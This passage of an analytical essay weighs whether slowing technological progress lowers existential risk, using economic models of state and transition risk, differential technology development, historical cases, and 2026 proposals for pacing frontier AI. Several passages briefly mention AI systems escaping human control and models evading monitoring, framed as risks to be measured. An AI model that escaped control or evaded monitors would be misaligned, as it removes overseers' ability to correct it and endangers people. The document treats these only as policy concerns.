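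High risks may also be easier to reduce than low ones, as Wiblin suggested to Cowen. If so, a pessimist could expect the same effort to reduce risk more. None of this makes extinction less bad for people alive today. But if the danger is high and permanent, counting future generations adds only a few centuries of expected human survival, and the conclusion moves back towards the one reached by counting only the present generation.

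### Leaving out possible people

On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose, count morally, so failing to create future generations harms nobody. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates that on this view extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person on average, a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty or disease. Reducing the risk would still be very important but would no longer outweigh everything else. The speed of progress would also matter if some people now alive might survive to enjoy far better technology, because those who die of old age first would miss it. In a later paper on superintelligence, Bostrom accepts much higher risks than in *Astronomical Waste*, largely because he counts only people who already exist.

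Leaving out future generations can weaken the case for faster technological progress. In Clancy's model, the danger from engineered viruses begins after about 15 years, while the average person waits 74 years for the benefits of new science. Most of the people who would benefit are not yet born, so ignoring them removes more of the gain than of the danger.

A strict person-affecting view also has consequences that few people accept. Cowen discusses Parfit's example of a generation that buries nuclear waste, which kills millions of people many generations later. Burying the waste also changes when couples meet and conceive, so the victims would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are worth living, the burial has made none of them worse off. By the same reasoning, hardly anyone born in the distant future is harmed by present emissions or helped by present growth.

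One compromise is to give possible people less weight than present people, but if the future is very large, the weight has to be tiny to make much difference. Bostrom's conservative figure is 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, which would together outweigh everyone now alive even if each counted for only a millionth of a present life. If humanity will probably last only four more centuries, an ordinary discount on possible people's interests is enough to balance them against the interests of people alive today.

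### Discounting them

Cowen objects that, at the discount rates companies use, almost nothing that happens in the distant future would matter today. At 5% a year, ten billion lives in 500 years count for about a quarter of one life now. He also imagines astronauts who travel close to the speed of light and return centuries later, having aged only a little. He thinks it would be absurd to care less about their safety because they fly faster.

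This is a strong objection to impatience, but uncertainty about whether future people will exist is a separate reason to discount. *High risk, low reward* argues that extinction risk alone gives pessimists a substantial discount rate. A risk of 20% a century has the same effect as a discount rate of about 0.22% a year. In the example of the ten-year delay, if the years of waiting are given no value, launching now is better at any rate above about 0.12% a year.

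Bostrom writes that the argument for safety can survive some discounting, though this is true only if the rate is extremely low or falls over time. If the rate is a constant 0.1% a year and yearly welfare stays the same, the whole future is worth at most 1,000 years at the present level. A one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival is then worth about ten years rather than 10 million. The table applies the thresholds from both examples to several views of the future, again holding yearly welfare constant.

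| View of the future | Worth in years of present welfare | Delay ten years to cut risk by one point? | Speed up science, on specialists' forecasts? | Speed up science, on superforecasters' forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% discount rate | 33 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1% discount rate | 100 | No | Depends on version | Yes |
| 20% risk every century | 400 | No | Depends on version | Yes |
| 0.1% discount rate | 1,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
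| 100,000 years, no discount | 100,000 | Yes | No | No |

If incomes keep growing by 1% a year, the future is worth more at any given discount rate. Clancy calculates that, with this growth, a discount rate below 1.4% would justify opposing faster science under the specialists' forecasts in the preferred version, while under the superforecasters' forecasts the rate would have to be below about 0.05%. American government guidance from 2023 recommends a discount rate of 1.1% for the most distant effects.

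A high discount rate weakens the case for long-run growth as well as the case for safety. At 3% a year, a benefit that arrives after 74 years counts for about a ninth of its full value. Anyone who uses such a rate to dismiss the loss of future generations cannot also defend faster progress by pointing to centuries of compounding growth.

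## Would slower progress be safer

Slower progress helps future generations only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe, and it might not. It would give people more time to prepare for a dangerous invention, but it would also keep them longer in a world that already has nuclear weapons. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether danger builds up with time or comes with each new technology.

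### What sets the end date

In Ord's four-decade example, a burst of research gains a decade if an asteroid ends humanity but loses one if a new weapon does. The Forethought essay applies this reasoning to moving everything forward by a year, including science, the economy, laws and moral norms. People always skip a year at today's quality of life, but they gain one at the quality of the final year only if the end date is fixed. If the end also comes a year sooner, Ord compares the result to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, where listeners reach the best songs sooner but hear one song fewer.

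Asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and the death of the Sun would happen when they do regardless of human progress. Nuclear war, running out of resources or a slow decay into bureaucracy would probably come sooner if everything else did. When it is unclear which kind of ending to expect, bringing progress forward is good on average if the chance that the end date is fixed, multiplied by the quality of life in the final year, is greater than the quality of life today. In the four-decade example, today scores 10 and the extra decade 14, so the chance of a fixed date has to exceed 71%. On Jones's scale with gamma at 2, where American life today scores 6 out of a possible 7, it has to exceed 86%. If life could become 100 times as good as it is now, anything above 1% would be enough.

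The historical record is consistent with either ending. Ord thinks economists missed the problem because progress usually continues forever in their models. Each year can then take its improvement from the next, because there is always a next year. Ord finds this uncomfortably like a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Progress might instead lengthen the future by protecting people from natural disasters. Ord would welcome that argument but doubts that the effect is large, since natural extinction risk is already very low.

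### Danger that builds up with time

Ord's two simple cases leave out the possibility that progress carries humanity through a dangerous period and into a safe one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner build their argument for speed on it. In their first model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, which covers protective inventions such as vaccines as well as dangerous ones such as methods for designing viruses. This is state risk. The risk that people run at any one level is the hazard rate there multiplied by the time they spend there, and the faster technology advances, the less time that is. Adding up all the levels gives

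cumulative risk = sum over technology levels of (hazard rate ÷ speed of progress).

The chance of never having a catastrophe is *e*<sup>−*X*</sup>, where *X* is the cumulative risk and *e* is about 2.718.

Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage that takes 100 years at the present speed, with a hazard rate of 0.5% a year. The chance of surviving it is 61%. At double the speed, the stage takes 50 years and the chance is 78%. In this model, speeding up also helps when the danger is greater, provided that people are going to pass through the stage anyway. At a hazard rate of 2% a year, doubling the speed raises the chance of survival from 13% to 36%. One commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected instead that speeding up would backfire if the peak of danger ahead were high enough.

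Stopping technological progress is the worst policy in the model. If technology stays forever at a level where the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37%, and of surviving 10,000 about one in 20,000. Going backwards would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its 1924 state. The hazard rate may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again. If such setbacks kept happening, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

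Aschenbrenner's *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* turns this into the slogan that "it is growth that leads to safety". The model supports a weaker claim. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so acceleration cannot make it more likely, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out. They acknowledge that acceleration can still bring it sooner, which is the loss that Ord describes. A world that stopped at a hazard rate of 0.01% a year would last about 10,000 years on average, while one that advanced to a permanent rate of 0.1% would last only about 1,000. Their case for speed therefore needs a reason to expect the hazard rate to fall towards zero.

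### Why the danger might rise and then fall

Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit both held versions of the time of perils hypothesis before economists modeled it. But if technology has raised the hazard rate so far, expecting the trend to reverse may be wishful thinking. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect a reversal, based on the idea that safety is a luxury. Poor people accept dangerous technologies in exchange for extra consumption, then spend more on safety as they grow richer. Economists describe a similar pattern, the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises with income and then falls as people pay to clean it up.

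In the full model, society chooses how much of its possible consumption to give up for safety. The numerical example assumes that doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate if society does nothing to reduce it, and that halving consumption to pay for safety cuts the hazard rate to a quarter. When technology doubles, people could keep their old standard of living, spend the whole gain on safety and end up with half the original hazard rate. If spending the whole gain on safety did not lower the hazard rate, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to nothing, and the speed of growth would make no difference.

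How much people choose to spend on safety depends on gamma. If gamma is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life, so extra goods become less valuable while survival remains worth about as much. Safety spending then rises fast enough to give humanity some chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. If gamma is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls towards zero, but too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe. If gamma is below 1, the hazard rate levels off above zero.

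Trammell and Aschenbrenner set gamma at 1.5, growth at 2% a year and today's hazard rate at 0.1% a year. For roughly 25 years, people give up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rate climbs to about 0.16%. After that, spending on safety becomes worthwhile and the hazard rate starts to fall. In the long run, consumption grows by 0.8% a year instead of 2%, because the rest of the gain from technology goes to safety. The hazard rate then falls by 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%.

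Jumping ten years ahead today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten years of risk at slightly more than 0.1% a year. This favours speed, but only modestly. Bringing the world's technology forward by a decade would be an extraordinary achievement, yet a safety measure that removed one percentage point of risk would do more good. The numbers are also only illustrative, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose them partly to make the rise and fall easy to see.

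Growth also affects safety through expectations, because people who expect a richer future have more to lose and spend more on safety now. Doubling the level of technology changes safety policy about as much as halving the discount rate, so economic growth could partly replace the moral argument for caring about future generations as a reason to spend on safety. But slow growth may not be enough to prevent catastrophe. On the same numbers, if technology grew in proportion to the fourth power of time, it would keep improving forever, yet catastrophe would still be certain eventually. A temporary boom is also harmful if it comes before people start spending on safety, because it raises the hazard rate for a while without bringing the safe period closer.

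### Danger that comes with each invention

Transition risk, by contrast, depends on which inventions people make, not how quickly they make them. Ten inventions that each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe leave a 60% chance of survival, whether people make them over a century or a decade. Skipping three of them raises the chance to 70%. The same is true of Bostrom's urn, where drawing the balls faster doesn't change how many are black.

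A reader made the comparison with the urn in a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner's 2019 Effective Altruism Forum post introducing the first version of the theory. The reader also likened the disagreement to crossing a field in the rain. Running keeps a person drier if the rain is falling, but if the drops hung motionless in the air, a runner would hit as many as a walker.

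Speed can also change how dangerous each invention is. Ten laboratories that run risky experiments at the same time may learn less from one another's accidents than if they took turns. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this with a formula in which the yearly hazard can rise by a larger or smaller proportion than speed does. The table applies their formula to the ten inventions.

| If doubling the speed makes the yearly hazard | Survival at present speed | Survival at double speed |
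|---|---|---|
| rise by 41% | 60% | 70% |
| double | 60% | 60% |
| quadruple | 60% | 36% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a complete halt would be the safest policy if all danger came from new inventions. But both kinds of risk exist, and in the December 2025 version of their paper they look for the growth rate that minimises the total. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, that rate can be finite when haste makes inventions more dangerous, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

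An example shows how much room this leaves for slowing down. Suppose humanity faces the ten inventions during the 100-year stage, and doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard from inventing. The table gives the chance of surviving both dangers at two levels of state risk.

| Speed of progress | State risk of 0.5% a year | State risk of 0.05% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Double | 28% | 35% |
| Present | 36% | 57% |
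| Half | 28% | 70% |
| One-third | 19% | 73% |
| One-tenth | 1% | 58% |

With the higher state risk, the present speed is close to the best. With the lower one, the best speed is about a third of the present one, and even a tenth is slightly better than no change. 2PM tells executives that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions", but the conditions in the second column, a fairly low state risk and inventions that become more dangerous when people hurry, do not look narrow.

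In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth is often safer even when haste adds to the danger, because people spend more on safety as the danger rises. They warn that this effect depends on measures that protect against several experiments at once. Testing sewage for new diseases, for example, costs the same however many laboratories are at work, so running experiments at the same time saves money. Protective equipment offers no such saving because it has to be bought for each laboratory.

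### Safety that cannot be hurried

Doubling the speed of progress halves the length of the dangerous stage only if protection arrives twice as fast. Some protection takes a fixed number of years to develop. Governments need time to negotiate treaties and learn to enforce them, and a new generation of officials may have to grow up with a technology before it is well regulated. If the 100-year stage ends only when such institutions mature, faster technological progress doesn't shorten it. If faster progress also doubles the hazard rate, from 0.5% to 1% a year, the chance of surviving the stage falls from 61% to 37%.

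Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme example, in which protection improves with the square of time, whatever happens to technology. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 1% a year. If the danger from technology grows with the square root of time, the chance of surviving for ever is 98%. If technology speeds up so that the danger grows with time to the power of 1.5, the chance of surviving the first century is 83% and the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

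AI may be a case of this. Readers of Aschenbrenner's post cited arguments by two AI safety writers, Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that safe advanced AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and that extra people and computing power speed up unsafe AI more. If so, slower growth would give safety researchers time that extra funding could not replace. One reply was that resources matter more than time, because a poor and reckless society could waste any number of extra years. This reply is good where more money produces more safety research, but problems that researchers have to solve one step at a time will still take time even with more funding.

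The argument for speed also depends on all technologies advancing together. Suppose a method for making deadly viruses will spread in 2035 and a reliable defence will arrive in 2045. If both come five years earlier, the dangerous gap is still ten years, but if only the method does, the gap grows to 15. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay by an advocate of growth, cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner to support the claim that faster AI is the answer to AI risk. Their result concerns balanced progress across all technologies, so it provides little evidence about the effects of accelerating only one.

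### Planners who ignore the danger

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model discounts the future in the ordinary way, but it does respond to danger. If nobody responded, the hazard rate in their example would start at 0.1% a year and rise as technology advanced. There would be an even chance of catastrophe within about 135 years at 2% growth, 207 years at 1% growth and 693 years with no growth. Catastrophe would eventually be certain at any of these rates, so slower growth would only delay it, but several extra centuries of human life are worth having.

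Spending gives some support to both views. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. They consider this a great underestimate because it leaves out the cost of regulations and of measures meant for smaller disasters that also help against the largest ones. Three hundred years ago, hardly anyone had thought that humans might cause their own extinction, and nobody spent anything on preventing it. Spending has therefore risen, as the theory predicts, but they also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who find the present response far too small even when the future is discounted at conventional rates.

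The most damaging criticism of the paper's first version on the Effective Altruism Forum was that it treated the world as one decision-maker. A single planner weighing consumption against danger would spend nothing on nuclear weapons, and would have prepared properly for Covid-19 after the earlier SARS outbreak. Real governments each count only part of the benefit of safety. A country with 4% of the world's people that ignores everyone else will value a reduction in global risk at a twenty-fifth of its worth. A defender of the paper replied that neglecting future generations reduces safety spending much more than neglecting foreigners does. But a government that fears conquest may risk everyone's survival however rich it is, and extra wealth then pays for more weapons as well as more safety.

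Competition between AI developers raises the same problem. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that the risk from artificial general intelligence, or AI as capable as people across most tasks, depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as on the technology. Growiec and Prettner add that the Kuznets curve can fail if countries coordinate badly or if an early AI system's aims become fixed before people are rich enough to insist on safety. Slowing down is not necessarily safer in a race, since a developer that slows down alone may lose the lead to a less careful rival.

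Forum readers raised two further objections to the first version. Its curves ran over centuries, while many people expect the danger from AI within decades, perhaps too soon for greater wealth to help. It also tied danger to the production of consumer goods. According to *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's work, Thorstad objected that technology itself probably drives the worst risks, so the model gave little reason to expect them to fall. The later versions answer this objection by making the hazard rate depend on technology, but they still assume a single sensible planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now say that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion.

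### Slowing down in order to learn

People often don't know how dangerous a technology is until they have used it or watched it for some years. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, which requires a larger and possibly irreversible rollout, from learning by waiting, which only takes time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology is worth 100 if it is safe and −500 if it is dangerous, with a 10% chance of danger. Full use at once is worth 40 on average. If waiting a year would show whether it is dangerous and lose 5% of the benefit, waiting is worth about 86. If only use can show this, waiting is worth less than full use at once, but a one-year trial at a tenth of full scale is worth about 81, because it limits the damage to 50 and still shows whether to continue.

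Koh and Sanguanmoo study a firm that may know more than the regulator and gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee against a bad outcome. The limit caps how far the firm may expand the technology in each period, and the regulator raises or holds it as evidence arrives. Of the policies with that guarantee, the adaptive limit is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. The proof still holds if time also allows people to build institutions or develop remedies. But an unused technology does no harm in their model, so waiting only delays the benefits. The model leaves out Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main worry, a danger that is already present and grows with every year of waiting.

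*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models both kinds of risk for one AI company. AI systems already in use might escape human control in any month (state risk), and training each more capable system adds transition risk. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so by itself it adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. It helps only if the company uses the extra time to make later systems safer.

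Gan's scenario covers the period between AI that can do all software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the safer plan, the company first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then follows its original path up to a year behind schedule. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's delay it needs only an eighth of the total to repeat research that would have taken half. The rest can go to safety work. This plan cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

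The 8% is not a forecast, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan assumes that safety research using all computing power would halve the danger in about three months. If the research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no plan can both keep the monthly risk near 1% and limit the delay to a year, the time a rival might need to catch up. The scenario still shows that "slower" is too vague a policy, because a pause without safety research adds months of danger and leaves the next system as risky as before.

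### Which case the real dangers fit

Nuclear weapons are the clearest state risk. As long as the arsenals exist, there is some chance of nuclear war every year, whether or not anyone invents anything. In the forum discussion, a defender of Aschenbrenner's paper guessed that most of the present risk comes from such existing dangers. On that guess, if the hazard rate were 1% a century, halting all growth might lower it only to 0.8%. But it is doubtful that faster progress would end the nuclear danger sooner. The largest cuts in arsenals came from agreements at the end of the Cold War, which depended more on politics than on wealth. New technology could even increase the danger by giving an advantage to whoever strikes first.

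Greenhouse gas emissions also build up over time, and technology offers a clear way to stop them. At current emissions, reaching clean energy 20 years earlier would avoid about 0.4°C of peak warming. Slowing the wrong technology can do harm. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of the movement against nuclear power, which delayed reactors while demand for electricity kept growing, so countries burned more coal. Climate change is also the best available test of the Kuznets curve, and the result so far is mixed. Emissions growth has slowed as the world has become richer, but emissions have not yet begun to fall.

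Engineered pathogens pose both one-time and continuing risks. An experiment that makes a virus more contagious carries a one-time risk of escape, and not doing the experiment avoids that risk. Once the method is public, anyone with the skill can use it in any later year, even if research stops. Delay before the method spreads leaves time to build defences. After it spreads, faster work on vaccines and detection shortens the period of danger, while a general slowdown prolongs it.

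Most people who worry about advanced AI expect transition risk to dominate, as in Gan's scenario. Delaying advanced AI could reduce that risk but would expose people to every other danger for longer. The next table shows what share of AI risk a ten-year delay would have to remove to offset the added risk from other dangers, counting only survival. It uses the 2022 tournament medians for extinction from AI and the 2026 summit median, which also counts permanent disempowerment. It assumes that advanced AI, if people survive its arrival, would immediately end the other dangers, which favors the case for faster progress.

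| Risk from AI | Other dangers 0.01% a year | Other dangers 0.1% a year | Other dangers 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 26% | impossible | impossible |
| 3% (specialists) | 3% | 33% | impossible |
| 25% (summit attendees) | 0.3% | 3% | 15% |

If the risk from AI is 25%, a ten-year delay is safer in every column of the table, even if it removes only a sixth of that risk. At the superforecasters' figure, a delay can be safer only if the other dangers are very small. If AI would not end those dangers, waiting for it adds less exposure to them than assumed in the table, which strengthens the case for delay.

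Halting AI for much longer would not mean halting all progress. *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out that regulation of nuclear power probably slowed American growth for 45 years without disaster, because other industries kept innovating. That is a fair answer to people who equate banning one technology with stagnation, but other industries would also keep producing dangerous inventions. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) accepts that another year's delay might reduce total risk, since AI probably carries the largest transition risk. It advises against waiting for centuries, because technologies such as synthetic biology and advanced nanotechnology would arrive in the meantime with their own transition risks.

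## Advancing some technologies and holding back others

Governments that cannot stop technology in general may still be able to change the order in which inventions arrive. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called this strategy differential technological development. It means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces the idea to the Mohists of China's Warring States era, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also spread knowledge of how to defend cities, so that wars of conquest would become impractical.

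Suppose again that a method for making deadly viruses will spread in 2035 and a reliable defence will arrive in 2045. If funders bring the defence forward by five years and regulators delay the method by three, the gap between them shrinks from ten years to two. With a 1% chance of catastrophe in each unprotected year, the chance of avoiding one throughout the gap rises from 90% to 98%.

Advancing a technology takes much less cooperation than holding one back. One foundation can fund a defensive technology, but a delay works only if everyone who could do the dangerous work refrains. If 20 laboratories could each publish a dangerous method, and each independently has a 90% chance of refraining, the chance that all of them refrain is about 12%.

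### Telling protective technologies from dangerous ones

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) judges a technology by its own risks and by its effect on the risks from other technologies. A safety technology makes an existing one less dangerous, as code locks do for nuclear warheads. A defensive technology limits the damage, as a vaccine does, and a substitute provides a similar benefit at less risk, as solar power does for coal. To advance such technologies and hold back riskier ones, people have to foresee these effects and be able to change when technologies are developed. The paper finds that both are sometimes possible. But some remedies build on the dangerous technology, so nobody can develop them first.

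Vitalik Buterin (2023), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a stricter test in *My techno-optimism*. A technology passes if it makes it easier to protect people than to attack them, and does so without giving a small group power over everyone else. He calls his position "d/acc", in which "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" for acceleration. Air filters and software that resists hacking pass both parts of the test. Bostrom's surveillance system might pass Sandbrink and colleagues' test if it prevented enough attacks, but it would fail Buterin's.

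Buterin thinks AI differs fundamentally from other technologies and deserves unusual care. In January 2025 he suggested building controls into AI hardware that would let international bodies cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Because he distrusts centralised power of this kind, he would design the controls so that they could only switch off all large systems together, not a single owner's.

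Private investors will fund some defensive work. 80,000 Hours described a start-up programme for defensive technologies that covers founders' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000. Such funding suits products with paying customers, such as security software. A network that tests sewage for new diseases mostly protects people who never pay for it, so it will probably need public money.

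### Safety as a product of progress

Crawford doubts that safety and progress conflict, because people have mostly become safer by inventing things. On American roads, for example, about 19 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 1923 and about 1.4 in 2023, a fall of 93%, according to the National Safety Council. Better brakes, seat belts, divided highways and emergency medicine helped.

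But Americans drove about 33 times as far in 2023, so the number of deaths rose from roughly 18,400 to almost 45,000. The population tripled, so the yearly risk to each person fell by only about a fifth. With existential risk, the total is what matters, so making each dangerous experiment ten times safer does not help if laboratories run 100 times as many.

Engineers also made cars safer by studying many crashes, but no one could learn from an extinction in this way. Crawford's acceptance of short moratoria is consistent with this limit, because a moratorium gives researchers time to work on protection before the first accident.

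### Von Neumann's objection

The mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on both the atomic bomb and the early computer, thought that holding back particular technologies was hopeless. In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) argued that helpful and harmful methods are so closely related that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs". The sciences behind them are so intertwined, he argued, that holding back one branch in the long run would require ending all technological progress. In his experience, military secrecy kept classified knowledge separate for perhaps five years, and he expected any division between useful and harmful subjects to disappear within a decade.

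This is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a much weaker one to a delay. In the virus example, the defence arrives ten years after the danger, so a separation lasting ten years would be enough.

AI illustrates von Neumann's point well. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a way to train AI systems using people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. The method made language models better at doing what people asked. It also helped OpenAI turn a raw text predictor into ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race that many safety researchers now want to slow.

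### How well people have separated them

Solar power is the best evidence that governments can deliberately advance a safer technology. Germany, Japan and others subsidised it when it was far too expensive to compete, and China later built factories on an enormous scale. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) attributes about 60% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market. Electricity from new large solar plants cost an average of 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 90% less than in 2010, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. BloombergNEF, a research company, put the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, down from more than $1,000 in 2010.

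Early subsidies had a lasting effect because manufacturers cut costs as they gain experience. If each doubling of total production lowers the cost by 20%, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, lower it by 89%. Whoever pays for the first doublings makes panels cheaper for every later buyer. Even so, world emissions have not begun to fall, because much of the new electricity has met growing demand. Cheap solar power does not replace existing coal plants unless it undercuts them or governments close them.

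Governments banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer and encouraged substitutes. Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which seemed ideal for refrigerators because they do not burn or poison people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited production and restricted trade with countries that had not joined, and richer countries later paid poorer ones to switch. Governments have since phased out almost 99% of the substances it covers. According to a 2022 international assessment, ozone over most of the world should recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

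CFCs were an unusually favourable case for holding back a technology. A small number of companies made most of them, the same companies could sell the substitutes, and scientists could detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere. When emissions of one CFC rose unexpectedly after 2012, researchers used monitoring stations to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. But many of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

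A secret weapons laboratory is much harder to detect. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people nearby. Yet no army appears to have used biological weapons on a large scale since 1945. The treaty may be only part of the reason, because armies gave up little by renouncing weapons that act slowly and can infect the side that releases them. Those drawbacks would not deter a group that wanted to kill as many people as possible.

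Von Neumann's objection is strongest for pathogen research. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000 in the hope of making a safer smallpox vaccine. The work also suggested that existing defences were weak and that somebody could rebuild smallpox, which killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century before doctors eradicated it.

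But in much of biology, protective work is easier to separate from dangerous work. Covid-19 vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year by one estimate, and their developers did not need to make the virus more dangerous. Air filters and far-ultraviolet lamps are of little use to an attacker. Companies that make DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, which limits access to a technique without ending research on it. Experiments that make a virus more contagious or deadly alarm critics most, but they are a small part of biology. The United States paused funding for some of them from 2014 to 2017, though scientists elsewhere were free to continue.

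### Adopting a technology slowly

People may also disagree about whether a technology is dangerous until they have some experience of it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2023) study this case in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, sectors that have adopted the technology suffer damage, and some cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely. They prove that the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster.

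A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. The risk in the first year is 2%. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to 8%, and the yearly risk to 0.8%. A sector should adopt the technology when its yearly gain exceeds the yearly risk multiplied by the damage a disaster would do to that sector.

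| Damage from a disaster, in years of gain | Best time to adopt |
|---|---|
| 25 | at once |
| 100 | after about 8 years |
| 300 | after about 19 years |

A company that writes film subtitles might belong in the first row and an electricity grid in the last. Unregulated businesses will adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a single tax on the technology helps but is usually not enough, since the right delay differs between sectors. They also find that if the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Investors in AI usually treat rapid progress as a reason to adopt it faster.

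The case for delay is weak if sectors can easily switch back, because mistakes then do little harm. It also fails if people can learn about the danger only through use, because a small trial is better than waiting, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's work on speed limits. The waiting times in the table would be wrong if the old technology were also seriously dangerous.

Extinction risk poses a more basic problem for the model, which assumes that a sector escapes the damage if it has not adopted the technology. Refusing to use AI would not protect a hospital from an AI that escaped human control, or from an engineered virus. If one early user is enough to cause the disaster, regulators have to control who develops the technology, because controlling who adopts it would come too late.

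### The dispute over limits on AI

Solar power can replace coal, but no one has a safer substitute for the most advanced AI, so the dispute over AI is largely about limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. Later that month, the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House that contains voluntary safety standards and provides for independent audits, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

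On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. In a passage quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), they argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Their proposal, published in OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

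They suggest perplexity as the yardstick, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones, so lower is better. Researchers often report its logarithm, called the loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed that each company promise not to pass an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

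Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures but objected that this one covers only the first stage of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems by being rewarded for success. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.90, but score 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

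A limit on the first stage would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Companies are also hard to compare because they test on different data and divide text into pieces differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises this problem but still considers the measure useful and wants every leading company to publish its scores. Kaplan would rather judge finished models by their capabilities, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies.

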